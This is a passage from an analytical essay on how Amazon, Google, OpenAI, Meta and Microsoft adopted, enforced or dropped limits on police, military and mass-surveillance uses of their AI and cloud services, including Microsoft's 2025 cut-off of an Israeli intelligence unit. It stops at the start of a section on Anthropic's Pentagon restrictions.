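The sheriff's office in Oregon is the clearest case of a customer that stopped using Amazon's system. More than 150 of the county's officers had run over a thousand searches in a year, and police said the system had led to dozens of arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies*. Amazon recommended that police accept only matches with a confidence score of at least 99%, but the sheriff's office set no minimum.

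The Washington County Sheriff's Office suspended its facial recognition programme indefinitely on the day Amazon announced its moratorium, and gave the moratorium as the reason, according to the office's *Summary of WCSO and Jail policy changes with public interest or impact*. The summary runs to August 2022 and lists no replacement. NEC or Clearview could presumably have supplied one, so Amazon's refusal may not fully explain why the programme stayed closed. The office had already paused its licence-plate readers, partly because of "growing community concerns", and later abandoned them. Other facial recognition systems would also probably have cost much more than the $12 a month it paid for Amazon's.

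Federal use of facial recognition has become extensive. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that law enforcement was the Department of Homeland Security's most common use of AI in 2025, and that ICE and the border agency relied heavily on facial recognition. Immigration agents carry an app called Mobile Fortify, which draws on government databases of more than 1.2 billion face images. Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that agents have used these images while detaining suspected undocumented immigrants and American protesters.

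The 2020 promises did little to prevent this. Amazon's and Microsoft's promises covered police departments, and the government could use other companies' software with its own photographs.

### Whether the promises still stand

Amazon first announced its pause for one year. In May 2021 it extended the pause "until further notice", according to Inquirer's *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). The terms that its cloud division, AWS, published in May 2026 still included the pause, although Amazon could have dropped it at any time.

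Amazon's announcement referred simply to "police use", but the rule in its terms is narrower. It bars police departments from using Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations, with an exception for missing persons. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports that archived copies of the terms include the words about criminal investigations only from 26 June 2020, sixteen days after the announcement. Amazon denies that it has relaxed the moratorium.

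The terms also set separate rules for "law enforcement agencies" that use Rekognition's face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must examine the evidence before an agency acts on a match in a way that could affect someone's civil liberties. Agencies must also tell the public how they use the technology and, except in emergencies, get independent approval, such as a warrant, before using it for sustained surveillance of a particular person.

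These conditions are sensible, but they would be unnecessary if the moratorium covered every law enforcement agency. Amazon defines a law enforcement agency as a government body whose main purpose is criminal investigation, arrest and prosecution, but it does not define a police department. The most natural reading is that the FBI is a law enforcement agency but not a police department, and so may compare faces if it follows the conditions.

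It is unclear whether the FBI uses Amazon's Rekognition for facial recognition. In January 2024, FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that the FBI had begun a project using Rekognition to find nudity, weapons and explosives in lawfully acquired images and videos. Rekognition can do this without comparing faces, and Amazon said nothing in the disclosure suggested a breach of its moratorium on police use. But neither Amazon nor the Justice Department would say whether the FBI had access to the facial recognition features. Computer Weekly also asked whether local police could use those features through the FBI, but the reply it published did not answer the question.

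A lawsuit in Missouri raises a more serious doubt about enforcement. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after police ran a blurred image of a masked attacker through a facial recognition system and it returned Gatlin as a possible match. The attack took place in December 2020, six months into the moratorium. In August 2026 Gatlin added AWS to the lawsuit and alleged that the system used Rekognition, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit*. No court has ruled on that allegation.

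AWS replied that its terms prohibit such use and that it expects customers to comply. It said it did not know how the St. Louis police had used the software because it does not access customers' content without their agreement. It promised to investigate any information that emerged in the case. The policy is reasonable, since few customers would want their cloud provider to read their files, but it leaves Amazon largely dependent on police forces to obey the rule or on outsiders to discover a breach. In Gatlin's case, the claim about Rekognition reached the court more than five years after the attack.

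Amazon could reduce this problem without inspecting photographs. It could require police customers to declare what they use Rekognition for, or disable face comparison on their accounts unless they need it to find missing people. Either measure would be easier to check than a sentence in the terms of service, although a police force might still avoid it by using a contractor's account.

IBM's promise was narrower than many people had assumed. In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract to build a biometrics platform for the British Home Office, with face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM said the contract was consistent with its promise because the system was not general-purpose and could not process video, which is normally needed to scan a crowd. That is a fair reading of Krishna's letter, but IBM had promoted its decision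 as a stand on policing.

Microsoft extended its limit to newer products. In May 2024 it updated the rules of its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models, to forbid facial recognition by or for US police departments. It also forbade police anywhere in the world to use the service to identify people in uncontrolled settings with live facial recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras. The second rule partly covered police outside the United States, whom Smith's 2020 promise had left out. General-purpose models can now interpret photographs, so a promise that covered only Microsoft's older facial recognition software would have become less useful over time.

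### Did the pauses lead to laws?

San Francisco and several other US cities had banned municipal use of facial recognition before June 2020. Washington state passed a law restricting police use in March 2020, after Microsoft lobbied for it, according to Consumer Reports. Many privacy experts thought the law was too weak. Microsoft opposed outright bans like San Francisco's, and the ACLU accused the company of seeking rules that would make police use more acceptable and so more common.

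The companies did not get the federal law they asked for. Christopher Padilla, an IBM vice president, urged Congress in a letter to pass the George Floyd Justice in Policing Act, which would have restricted facial recognition on police body cameras. The House passed the bill, but the Senate did not. Microsoft's condition for resuming sales to police is therefore still unmet.

King County in Washington state, where Amazon and Microsoft are based, is a more promising example of influence. In 2021 its council voted 9–0 to stop the sheriff and other county offices from using facial recognition (Biometric Update, *Washington county restricts facial recognition use by sheriff, country offices*). But the council cited inaccuracy, differences between demographic groups and the threat to civil liberties. Campaigners had raised all of these before the pauses, so the same research and protests could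 have produced both the companies' promises and the ban.

Better evidence would be council members citing the pauses, or laws passing earlier where police had depended on Amazon than where they used NEC. The Oregon sheriff's written explanation is evidence of this kind, but it concerns one office's policy, not a law.

Unlike Amazon's moratorium, King County's ban also stops the covered offices from obtaining information from facial recognition searches run by others, and it lets individuals sue over violations.

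The rule on other people's searches matters because police can use facial recognition through other agencies. Milwaukee police sent images to outside agencies that had the technology and asked them to look for matches. *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (Morales and Gutierrez, 2026) recounts that police admitted they were still doing this when a member of the city's Fire and Police Commission asked at a public meeting on 5 February 2026. Residents objected for hours, and commissioners discussed ordering the police chief to stop.

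The department announced its own ban the next day. It said it still considered the technology useful for finding violent criminals but valued public trust more. FOX6's *Milwaukee Police Department facial recognition technology banned* reports that the police union objected, saying that facial recognition only provides leads for further investigation and that oversight would be better than a ban. The chief could presumably reverse the decision, but the commission can question him in public and order him to stop. A supplier could not have prevented the borrowed searches just by refusing to sell to Milwaukee's police, and might never have learned of them.

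## Military bans that were dropped: Google, OpenAI and Meta

Amazon has kept its pause on police use in its terms for six years. Rules against military use have not lasted as well. OpenAI deleted one in January 2024, Meta made a large exception to one in November 2024, and Google withdrew one in February 2025. Google had adopted its rule, the oldest of the three, after a staff revolt.

### Google and Project Maven

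In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, a programme that uses AI to identify objects in video from military drones. Google had an 18-month contract to help. In April 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter demanding that the company pull out, according to Common Dreams (2018). The number of signatories later passed 4,000. The letter also demanded a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build technology for war (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018).

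The employees anticipated the objection that Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part in Maven. They replied that this made the work no less risky for Google, whose history and reach into people's lives set it apart from other companies. They were arguing about Google's responsibility and did not claim that the Pentagon would have to go without the software.

More than a dozen employees resigned, according to a Gizmodo report that Asaro and other academics cited when they backed the protest. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. The Intercept (2018) reported that she did not promise to refuse other military AI work.

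Leaked messages showed that Google executives thought Maven could bring in $250 million a year and lead to larger defence contracts, according to The Intercept (2019). The $250 million would have been less than 0.2% of the 2018 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so the larger contracts probably mattered more. In October 2018 Google also withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its new AI principles, but also that it lacked some of the required security certifications.

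Google had published those principles in June 2018. They listed applications that it would not "design or deploy", including weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Google also said that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The list might not have ruled out Maven itself. The ban covered technology whose main purpose was to injure people or directly facilitate injury, and software that labels objects in a video might fall outside it even if commanders use the labels to choose targets.

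### Who took over the Maven work

The Pentagon had plenty of other suppliers to choose from. More than 100 companies had attended an industry event on Maven in October 2017, according to Fortune (2018). Lawfare reports that the Maven team also kept using Google's algorithms after the contract ended, with another company maintaining them. Google's internal ethics review had approved a new vendor for the project.

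In early 2020, Apple bought the company that maintained the algorithms and stopped its Maven work. The company was probably Xnor.ai, a Seattle start-up whose role in Maven ended after Apple acquired it, according to GeekWire. Microsoft and Amazon also took on some of the work, according to Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018*.

Palantir, an American data company with many military and police customers, gained the most. It had been developing a platform to display Maven's data since 2018, and this became the Maven Smart System, in which the Pentagon later ran Claude. One of its Maven contracts, which began in September 2020, was worth $91.2 million, according to Poulson in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*. Google's work therefore moved almost entirely to other companies. Its departure presumably caused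 some delay while they learned the work, but nobody seems to have measured it.

### What Google removed in 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its principles with a version that has no list of forbidden applications. The changes are easiest to see side by side:

| Subject | 2018 principles | 2025 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy weapons, or other technology mainly meant to injure people or directly facilitate injury | No specific rule |
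| Surveillance | Google will not design or deploy technology for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No specific rule |
| International law and human rights | Google will not design or deploy technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Google will use "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align with widely accepted principles |
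| Other harm | Where there is a material risk, Google will proceed only if the benefits substantially outweigh it | Google will develop and deploy AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks |

Google kept its test of benefits against risks almost unchanged, but it can now apply the test to weapons, which the 2018 principles excluded whatever the benefits. The rule on international law is also weaker. Under the old rule, an outsider could in principle point to a product that broke it. Google's *Our AI Principles* instead commits the company to a process and lets it decide what oversight is appropriate.

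Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the change in Google's blog post *Responsible AI*, quoted in Fortune (2025). They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and that the G7 countries, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies had published shared frameworks for developing it safely. They also wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI. Google believed that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security.

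These reasons support working with democratic armed forces, which Google's principles already allowed, but they give less support to the particular deletions. Google had acknowledged in the 2018 principles that many technologies have several uses, and it banned only those whose main purpose was to injure. A democracy can also lead in AI without surveillance that violates international norms. Google mentioned neither weapons nor surveillance in its explanation.

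### OpenAI's deleted words

OpenAI did not announce its change. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed weapons development and "military and warfare" as examples. OpenAI then rewrote the page and removed "military and warfare", as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed. The new policy still prohibited customers from using the service to harm themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example.

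OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix said the remaining rules barred armed forces, like other users, from using the company's technology to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property or break into computer systems. An army could therefore use ChatGPT to process supply orders, which the old policy appeared to forbid, but not to design a missile.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that a rule covering only weapons would let OpenAI support the systems around them. She thought it would be disingenuous to help run a military command system while claiming no part in the use of its weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers, objected that the new policy emphasized legality over safety. Much weapons development is legal, and language models make factual errors that could get civilians killed.

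OpenAI said it changed the wording because the old version was unclear. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software used in critical infrastructure, and it told Army Technology that it did not know whether its ban on "military" use would have allowed this work. The ban was already weak. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and custom chatbots on OpenAI's site suggested that US military personnel were already using ChatGPT for paperwork.

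OpenAI's defence work soon moved beyond paperwork and software security. In December 2024 it agreed to work with Anduril, an American weapons maker, on systems that protect US forces from drones. In June 2025 the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million and mentioned "warfighting" as well as administration in the official notice. OpenAI fairly described the Anduril work as defensive, but software that helps bring down a drone is close to the use of a weapon. Suchman's prediction looks sound. Classified contracts followed in 2026.

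### Meta's licence and the Chinese army

Meta's ban was part of the licence for Llama, its family of open-weight models. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibited activities that risk death or bodily harm, including uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Anyone who downloaded the model agreed to the policy.

Researchers linked to the Chinese army used Llama 2 anyway. In June 2024 six authors, some from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, published a paper on ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence. Pomfret and Pang (2024) revealed the connection on 1 November in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. The researchers had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to answer military questions and hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command decisions. In a separate paper, two researchers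 at a Chinese state aircraft maker described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming an enemy's electronics.

The military value of ChatBIT is doubtful. The researchers used only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, a Meta research executive, called "a drop in the ocean". Meta had an interest in playing the matter down, but the number is small. The researchers claimed that ChatBIT beat some models that were about 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but their paper did not explain how they measured this or say whether the army had put ChatBIT into service. Pomfret and Pang could not confirm what it could do.

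Meta called any use of Llama by the Chinese army "unauthorized", but could do little more because Llama runs on the user's own computers. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* states that the company cannot see what people type into a downloaded model or what the model answers. Meta therefore depends on someone reporting a breach. In this case, the users had described their use of Llama in an academic paper.

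The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), which covers a later version of Llama, lets Meta terminate the licence of a user who breaks the terms. The user must then delete the model and stop using it. Meta has no technical means to enforce this, so if the user keeps the file, Meta can only sue, and the licence gives the courts of California exclusive jurisdiction.

A lawsuit against a Chinese military institute would be close to hopeless. The institute could ignore the court or claim the immunity that foreign states often have, and its copies of Llama would remain in China. Doubts about whether anyone can hold copyright in a model's parameters would also weaken Meta's claim, and even a victory would not remove the model from other people's computers.

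Three days after the report on ChatBIT, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US agencies and contractors working on defence and national security. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) lists 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir. Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents. Scale AI was adapting it for planning operations and finding adversaries' vulnerabilities, which is much closer to combat. Meta had probably planned the exception before the ChatBIT story appeared, because it is unlikely to have arranged all this in three days. According to NDTV, Meta made a similar offer to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

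Unlike Google and OpenAI, Meta left its written rule in place, and its 2025 *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* contains the same words about military use. Government agencies and others can request permission for a prohibited use by emailing Meta, which decides case by case. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the policy which armed forces it still applies to.

The ban had mainly constrained organisations that respect contracts, such as American defence companies with lawyers and reputations to protect. Meta's exception freed those organisations, while the Chinese institutes had already ignored the ban without any visible penalty. In August 2026 Meta released a new open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). This standard open-source licence does not restrict military use or any other use.

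### Why the companies changed their rules

The companies may have dropped their bans because they wanted defence contracts, were following competitors, had changed their minds about national security, or faced less resistance from staff. These explanations can all be partly true. The companies' public statements do little to show how much each one mattered, and the timing and scope of each change are better evidence.

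The prospect of contracts explains OpenAI's change better than Google's or Meta's. OpenAI's old policy, read plainly, ruled out the Pentagon as a customer, and the company said openly that it wanted some national security work. Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, noted at the time that the narrower rule could open a lucrative market. Google had less to gain, because in December 2022, with its pledge still in force, it had won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. However, the pledge may have kept it out of weapons projects that never became public. Meta gave Llama away, so any commercial benefit was indirect. Clegg expected one open-source standard to spread around the world, as Linux and Android had, and wanted it to be American.

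Pressure from competitors explains the changes at Meta and Google better than the one at OpenAI, which acted first. Meta made its exception in the same month that Anthropic offered Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies, and *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* treats the two moves as a shift in the industry. Meta was also competing with Chinese developers of open-weight models. That rivalry continued to influence its licences, since Meta released Muse Glimmer partly to win developers back from Chinese models, according to *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026). By February 2025 Google's main American competitors had all opened their models to defence agencies. But OpenAI had done so while keeping a rule against weapons, so competition doesn't explain why Google had to delete its own.

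The companies may also have relaxed their bans because their view of national security changed. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and growing tension with China made military work more respectable in the technology industry. If this had been the main reason, a company would have relaxed its rule for democracies and kept it for everyone else. Meta did roughly that by exempting the United States and four close allies. Google argued for cooperation among democracies but withdrew its pledge for all customers, and OpenAI deleted its ban on "military and warfare" for every country's armed forces. Both companies may have thought that sanctions and export laws already excluded hostile governments, but their published rules still became looser than their stated reasons required.

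Staff pressure matters mostly at Google, where employees had openly forced the company to act. By 2024 its management was much less willing to give way. That April, Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and it kept the contract. This shows that employees' objections to military work had less effect, but not that fewer employees objected. No comparable staff campaign had produced the bans at OpenAI and Meta, so a decline in pressure is unlikely to explain why those companies dropped them.

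On this evidence, OpenAI mainly wanted defence work that its policy seemed to forbid. Meta had both commercial and national reasons to compete with China, and it is hard to tell them apart. Google's motives are the least clear. It probably wanted more freedom to pursue defence contracts, as its competitors were, and its employees could no longer prevent this as they once had.

### Whether the bans deserved to survive

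The companies have a good case against blanket bans. An army does many things that harm nobody, such as repairing aircraft, treating veterans and protecting its computers, and a ban on "military" use forbids these too. Some harmful uses may also be justified. A country resisting an invasion needs weapons, and its elected government arguably has a better claim than a software company to decide which ones. If developers in democracies refuse military work while those in authoritarian states accept it, the refusal could weaken the democracies without making war less violent.

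This argument is strong against OpenAI's old wording and Meta's, but weaker against Google's, which was never a blanket ban. To justify its change on the merits, Google would have had to argue that it should help build weapons, and it has not done so publicly.

Critics were angrier about Google for this reason. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, called the change a broken promise and the new language vague. Olson's *Google has made a dangerous U-turn on military artificial intelligence* described the pledge as one of the company's most important ethical positions. Another criticism, which applies to all three companies whether military AI is good or bad, is that a pledge does not bind a company that can withdraw it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

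The critics slightly overstate their case. Google's pledge lasted more than six years, and it was one of the reasons Google gave for withdrawing from a $10 billion competition. Because the promise was public, breaking it was conspicuous and somewhat damaged Google's reputation. But the critics are right that the pledge didn't stop Google once it wanted to change course. In 2018 Google had called its principles "concrete standards", while reserving in the same document "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". It set no minimum term or notice period, and it needed nobody else's consent to withdraw the principles.

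## Microsoft's cut-off of an Israeli intelligence unit

In September 2025, seven months after Google withdrew its pledge on weapons and surveillance, Microsoft switched off some of the cloud storage and AI services that a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense was using, citing its ban on mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft did not name the unit, but journalists identified it as Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the Israeli army. Microsoft's own review in the spring had found nothing wrong, but seven weeks before the cut-off, the journalists published an account of what the unit was storing.

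### Two reviews and a leak

Journalists had been reporting on the Israeli army's use of Microsoft products since early 2025, and some Microsoft employees were protesting against it. On 15 May, Microsoft (2025) announced the results of a first review, which it had conducted with help from an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used Microsoft's AI or its cloud computing service, Azure, to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms.

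On 6 August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published a joint investigation that suggested otherwise. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* drew on interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and on internal Microsoft documents obtained by the Guardian. In late 2021 Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won his support for giving the unit a separate area of Azure. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit every day to design it. Until then, the unit's own servers could hold the phone calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects. Azure let it keep the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank, and Israeli sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour".

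The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. That is enough space for about 200 million hours of audio, though the data was not necessarily all recorded calls. Dozens of Israeli army units buy cloud services from Microsoft, and the journalists could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

Three intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the unit had used the stored calls to plan airstrikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army lacked a good enough reason to arrest someone, it searched the calls for one. Other sources said the system had saved Israeli lives by identifying people who were planning attacks. Sariel's interest in it dated from a wave of stabbings in 2015, when many of the attackers were teenagers unknown to the security services.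 The best argument for recording everyone, which is mass surveillance, is that a list of known suspects is little use against such attackers.

The army said it complied with international law. After publication it added that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data and never had. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it sold the ministry cloud and AI services. Microsoft said that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that it had not known about any surveillance of civilians, and that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes.

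On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September, before the review was finished, Brad Smith told employees that the company had found evidence supporting "elements of" the Guardian's reporting and had disabled the services.

### What a host can learn without reading the data

The second review relied entirely on Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, wrote that Microsoft had never opened the ministry's files. The evidence he mentioned concerned the amount of Azure storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

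From records like these, a host can learn who the customer is, how much it stores, where, and which services it pays for, but not what the files contain. A bank that records its customers' calls and transcribes them with AI would get similar invoices. Microsoft therefore had to infer what the unit was doing by comparing its own records with what the journalists' sources had said. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reported that the review had found Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance of Palestinians, but Smith's wording was more cautious.

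Microsoft had good reasons not to open the unit's files. Hospitals, banks and governments put sensitive data on Azure because Microsoft promises not to read it, and they would stop trusting the company if it opened customers' files whenever someone made an accusation. Its investigators would also have had to listen to the private calls of the Palestinians whom the rule was supposed to protect.

As a result, a host with this policy can rarely discover a breach of its terms by itself. Anthropic caught the GTG-1002 hackers because it monitors what customers do with Claude, but a company that only rents out storage has no equivalent monitoring. It sees even less when the software runs on the customer's own machines. Microsoft acknowledged in May that its first review did not cover such software, or the government cloud services that the ministry bought from other companies. A supplier whose model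 runs inside a classified military network has much the same problem.

Privacy explains less of the failure than Smith implied. He said the Guardian's reporting was based partly on sources with information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". But some of the Guardian's best evidence came from Microsoft's own documents, which the company could have read at any time. According to +972 Magazine, these documents recorded that Unit 8200 intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. They apparently did not state the purpose, so they would not have proved a breach, but they were a good reason to ask what an interception unit wanted to store in such quantities.

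Some employees in Israel may have already known the answer. Microsoft's local executives had heard that the unit was running out of space for audio files, and an intelligence source said of them, "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out." Microsoft later investigated whether its Israeli staff had told headquarters everything they knew, according to Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties*.

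A cloud host can check how a customer uses its services without reading the customer's files. It can ask an intelligence agency what a project is for before signing the contract, and refuse if the answer is vague. It can ask again if the agency orders a very large amount of audio storage and translation. It can also require the customer to show that it is complying, as Microsoft eventually did. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, Microsoft wrote that it had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services was within the terms. Microsoft did not disclose whether the ministry tried. All these methods depend on honest answers, and the law may prevent a spy agency from giving them.

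### What stopped, and where the data went

Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions and the storage and AI services that came with them. It continued to sell the ministry software, professional services, and Azure cloud and AI services, including translation, and it kept up its cybersecurity work for Israel. The limit therefore applied to one unit's project and left most of Microsoft's relationship with the Israeli military intact.

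Rights groups asked Microsoft to do more. Amnesty International (2025) welcomed the decision but asked the company to investigate all its sales of surveillance and AI technology to Israel. A joint letter published in Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) called on Microsoft to suspend any business contributing to grave abuses by the Israeli military or other government bodies.

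The unit had probably moved its data by the time Microsoft acted. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* cites the Guardian's finding that up to 8,000 terabytes had left the Dutch data centre soon after the August article. Sources said the unit might be moving the data to Amazon Web Services, which the Israeli army already used to store some internal data. Neither Amazon nor the army responded to requests for comment. Microsoft has referred to press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor, but nobody has publicly confirmed where it ended up.

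The practical effect on the unit was probably small. Unnamed military officials told Israeli media that the unit had backed up the data in advance and that the army's capabilities were undamaged, though they had reason to play down any harm. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) reported that changing providers would take time and technical effort and might temporarily make intelligence analysis less efficient, but that analysts did not expect it to paralyse the unit.

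The move may even have put the data further from outside scrutiny. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry had warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was working on a similar law. Amazon and Google had agreed to build data centres in Israel under the government's Nimbus contract, partly to keep such data out of foreign regulators' reach, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). Microsoft had no such contract. If the calls went to an Amazon data centre in Israel, European courts and regulators would find it harder to intervene.

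### Protests, dismissals and the events of 2026

Employees had objected to the Israeli contracts well before August 2025. The group No Azure for Apartheid organised sit-ins and encampments, disrupted company events and demanded that Microsoft cut all ties with Israel. Microsoft fired two employees who had protested at its 50th anniversary celebration in April 2025, according to TRT World's *Microsoft disables Israeli defence ministry's use of its cloud, AI services*. By the cut-off, it had fired five people in connection with the protests, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud*.

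An employer can reasonably discipline people for occupying its offices or shouting down a speech. But Microsoft depends on employees to report misuse that it cannot see, and some may have concluded that raising the subject was risky. It has since created Trusted Technology Review, a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. The reports go to a team inside Microsoft, so no outsider can check what happens to them.

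The protests continued after the cut-off. In July 2026, a Microsoft technician in Italy resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and urged his colleagues to act, according to ynet's *הצטרפו לאינתיפאדת עובדים. מיקרוסופט מזינה רצח עם בפלסטין* (2026).

In May 2026 Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, announced that he was leaving. Documents cited in earlier reports suggested that he had helped expand Microsoft's relationship with Unit 8200 after the 2021 meeting. The Decoder, citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reported that several managers in the subsidiary's governance division had also left and that Microsoft France would temporarily run the Israeli business. Microsoft did not mention the departures in its June summary, so the only public evidence connecting them with the investigation comes from press reports.

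Microsoft wrote in the summary that Covington had finished its work and that the factual findings were unchanged. It promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, regular reviews of how its policies apply when circumstances change, and better guidance for staff. It will also look at how it oversees employees who hold security clearances outside the United States. This could matter a lot because an employee with an Israeli clearance may learn things that the law forbids them to tell headquarters. Microsoft plans to give updates on this work in its annual human rights report, but it did not promise an outside audit of the new checks.

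### A standing rule or a response to the press

Microsoft deserves more credit than its critics usually give it. The rule was in its standard terms before the scandal, and Smith said the company had applied the principle behind it everywhere for more than two decades. Microsoft enforced the rule against the defence ministry of Israel, a close American ally, during a war. No large American technology company had taken such a step against Israel before. In internal documents from 2023, Microsoft had predicted that the partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. That is little for a company with annual revenue of about $280 billion, but the decision also risked other Israeli government business.

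Yotam Berger (2025), a legal scholar and former clerk at Israel's Supreme Court, argues in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* that a technology company may be one of the few bodies able to stop an abusive intelligence programme. He reasons that courts tend to defer to governments on national security and that an intelligence service under pressure to prevent another attack is unlikely to restrain itself. But he warns that a company could cut off a lawful and justified programme, and that security agencies may respond by avoiding foreign suppliers. It is also unclear how far a cut-off should extend, since intelligence officers presumably use Word and Excel as well.

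The case against Microsoft rests mainly on the order of events. The unit had reportedly used Azure for this purpose since 2022, Microsoft's engineers had helped to build the system, and the company's first review had cleared the ministry. IPJC (2026), a faith-based group, emphasised that the Guardian, not Microsoft's own checks, had found the misuse. In a shareholder proposal that July, it asked the board to report on how well those checks work. The group overstated one point by claiming that Microsoft "confirmed" the Guardian's account, but its main criticism is sound.

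Microsoft may also have been worried about European law. Some of the data was stored in Europe, and a complaint under the EU's data protection law followed. A company that feared legal trouble in the Netherlands might have made the same decision even if it cared little about principle. The public record does not show how much legal risk influenced Microsoft.

The rule seems to have been genuine but nearly useless until someone outside the company supplied the evidence. It then gave Microsoft a contractual reason to end the services, and gave employees and investors a promise to hold the company to. Without the rule, Microsoft could more easily have replied that a customer's intelligence work was none of its business.

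Relying on disclosure has serious drawbacks, however. It took more than three years in this case and required leaked documents and intelligence officers willing to talk to reporters. Few surveillance programmes are likely to produce such sources, particularly in countries that jail people for talking to journalists. Publication also warned the customer, which had seven weeks to move its data before Microsoft acted. Microsoft could have frozen the data while it investigated, but that would have been a drastic step to take against a government on the evidence of one newspaper article.

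Microsoft now faces similar questions about ICE, the American immigration agency. According to IPJC, employees have filed internal ethics reports about ICE's use of Microsoft's cloud, and the company has replied that it does not believe ICE uses it for mass surveillance. Unless Microsoft has found a better way to check how customers use its cloud, this assurance deserves about as much confidence as the one it gave about Israel in May 2025.

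## Anthropic's two limits on Pentagon use

Anthropic could not switch off the models it supplied to the Pentagon, whereas Microsoft could switch off the services Unit 8200 was using because they ran on Microsoft's own servers. Anthropic relied instead on two prohibitions in its terms of use. In February 2026 it refused to drop them, despite the US government's threat to bar it from defence work.

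Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit Anthropic filed against the government that March. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), dated 27 August.

### What Anthropic allowed and refused

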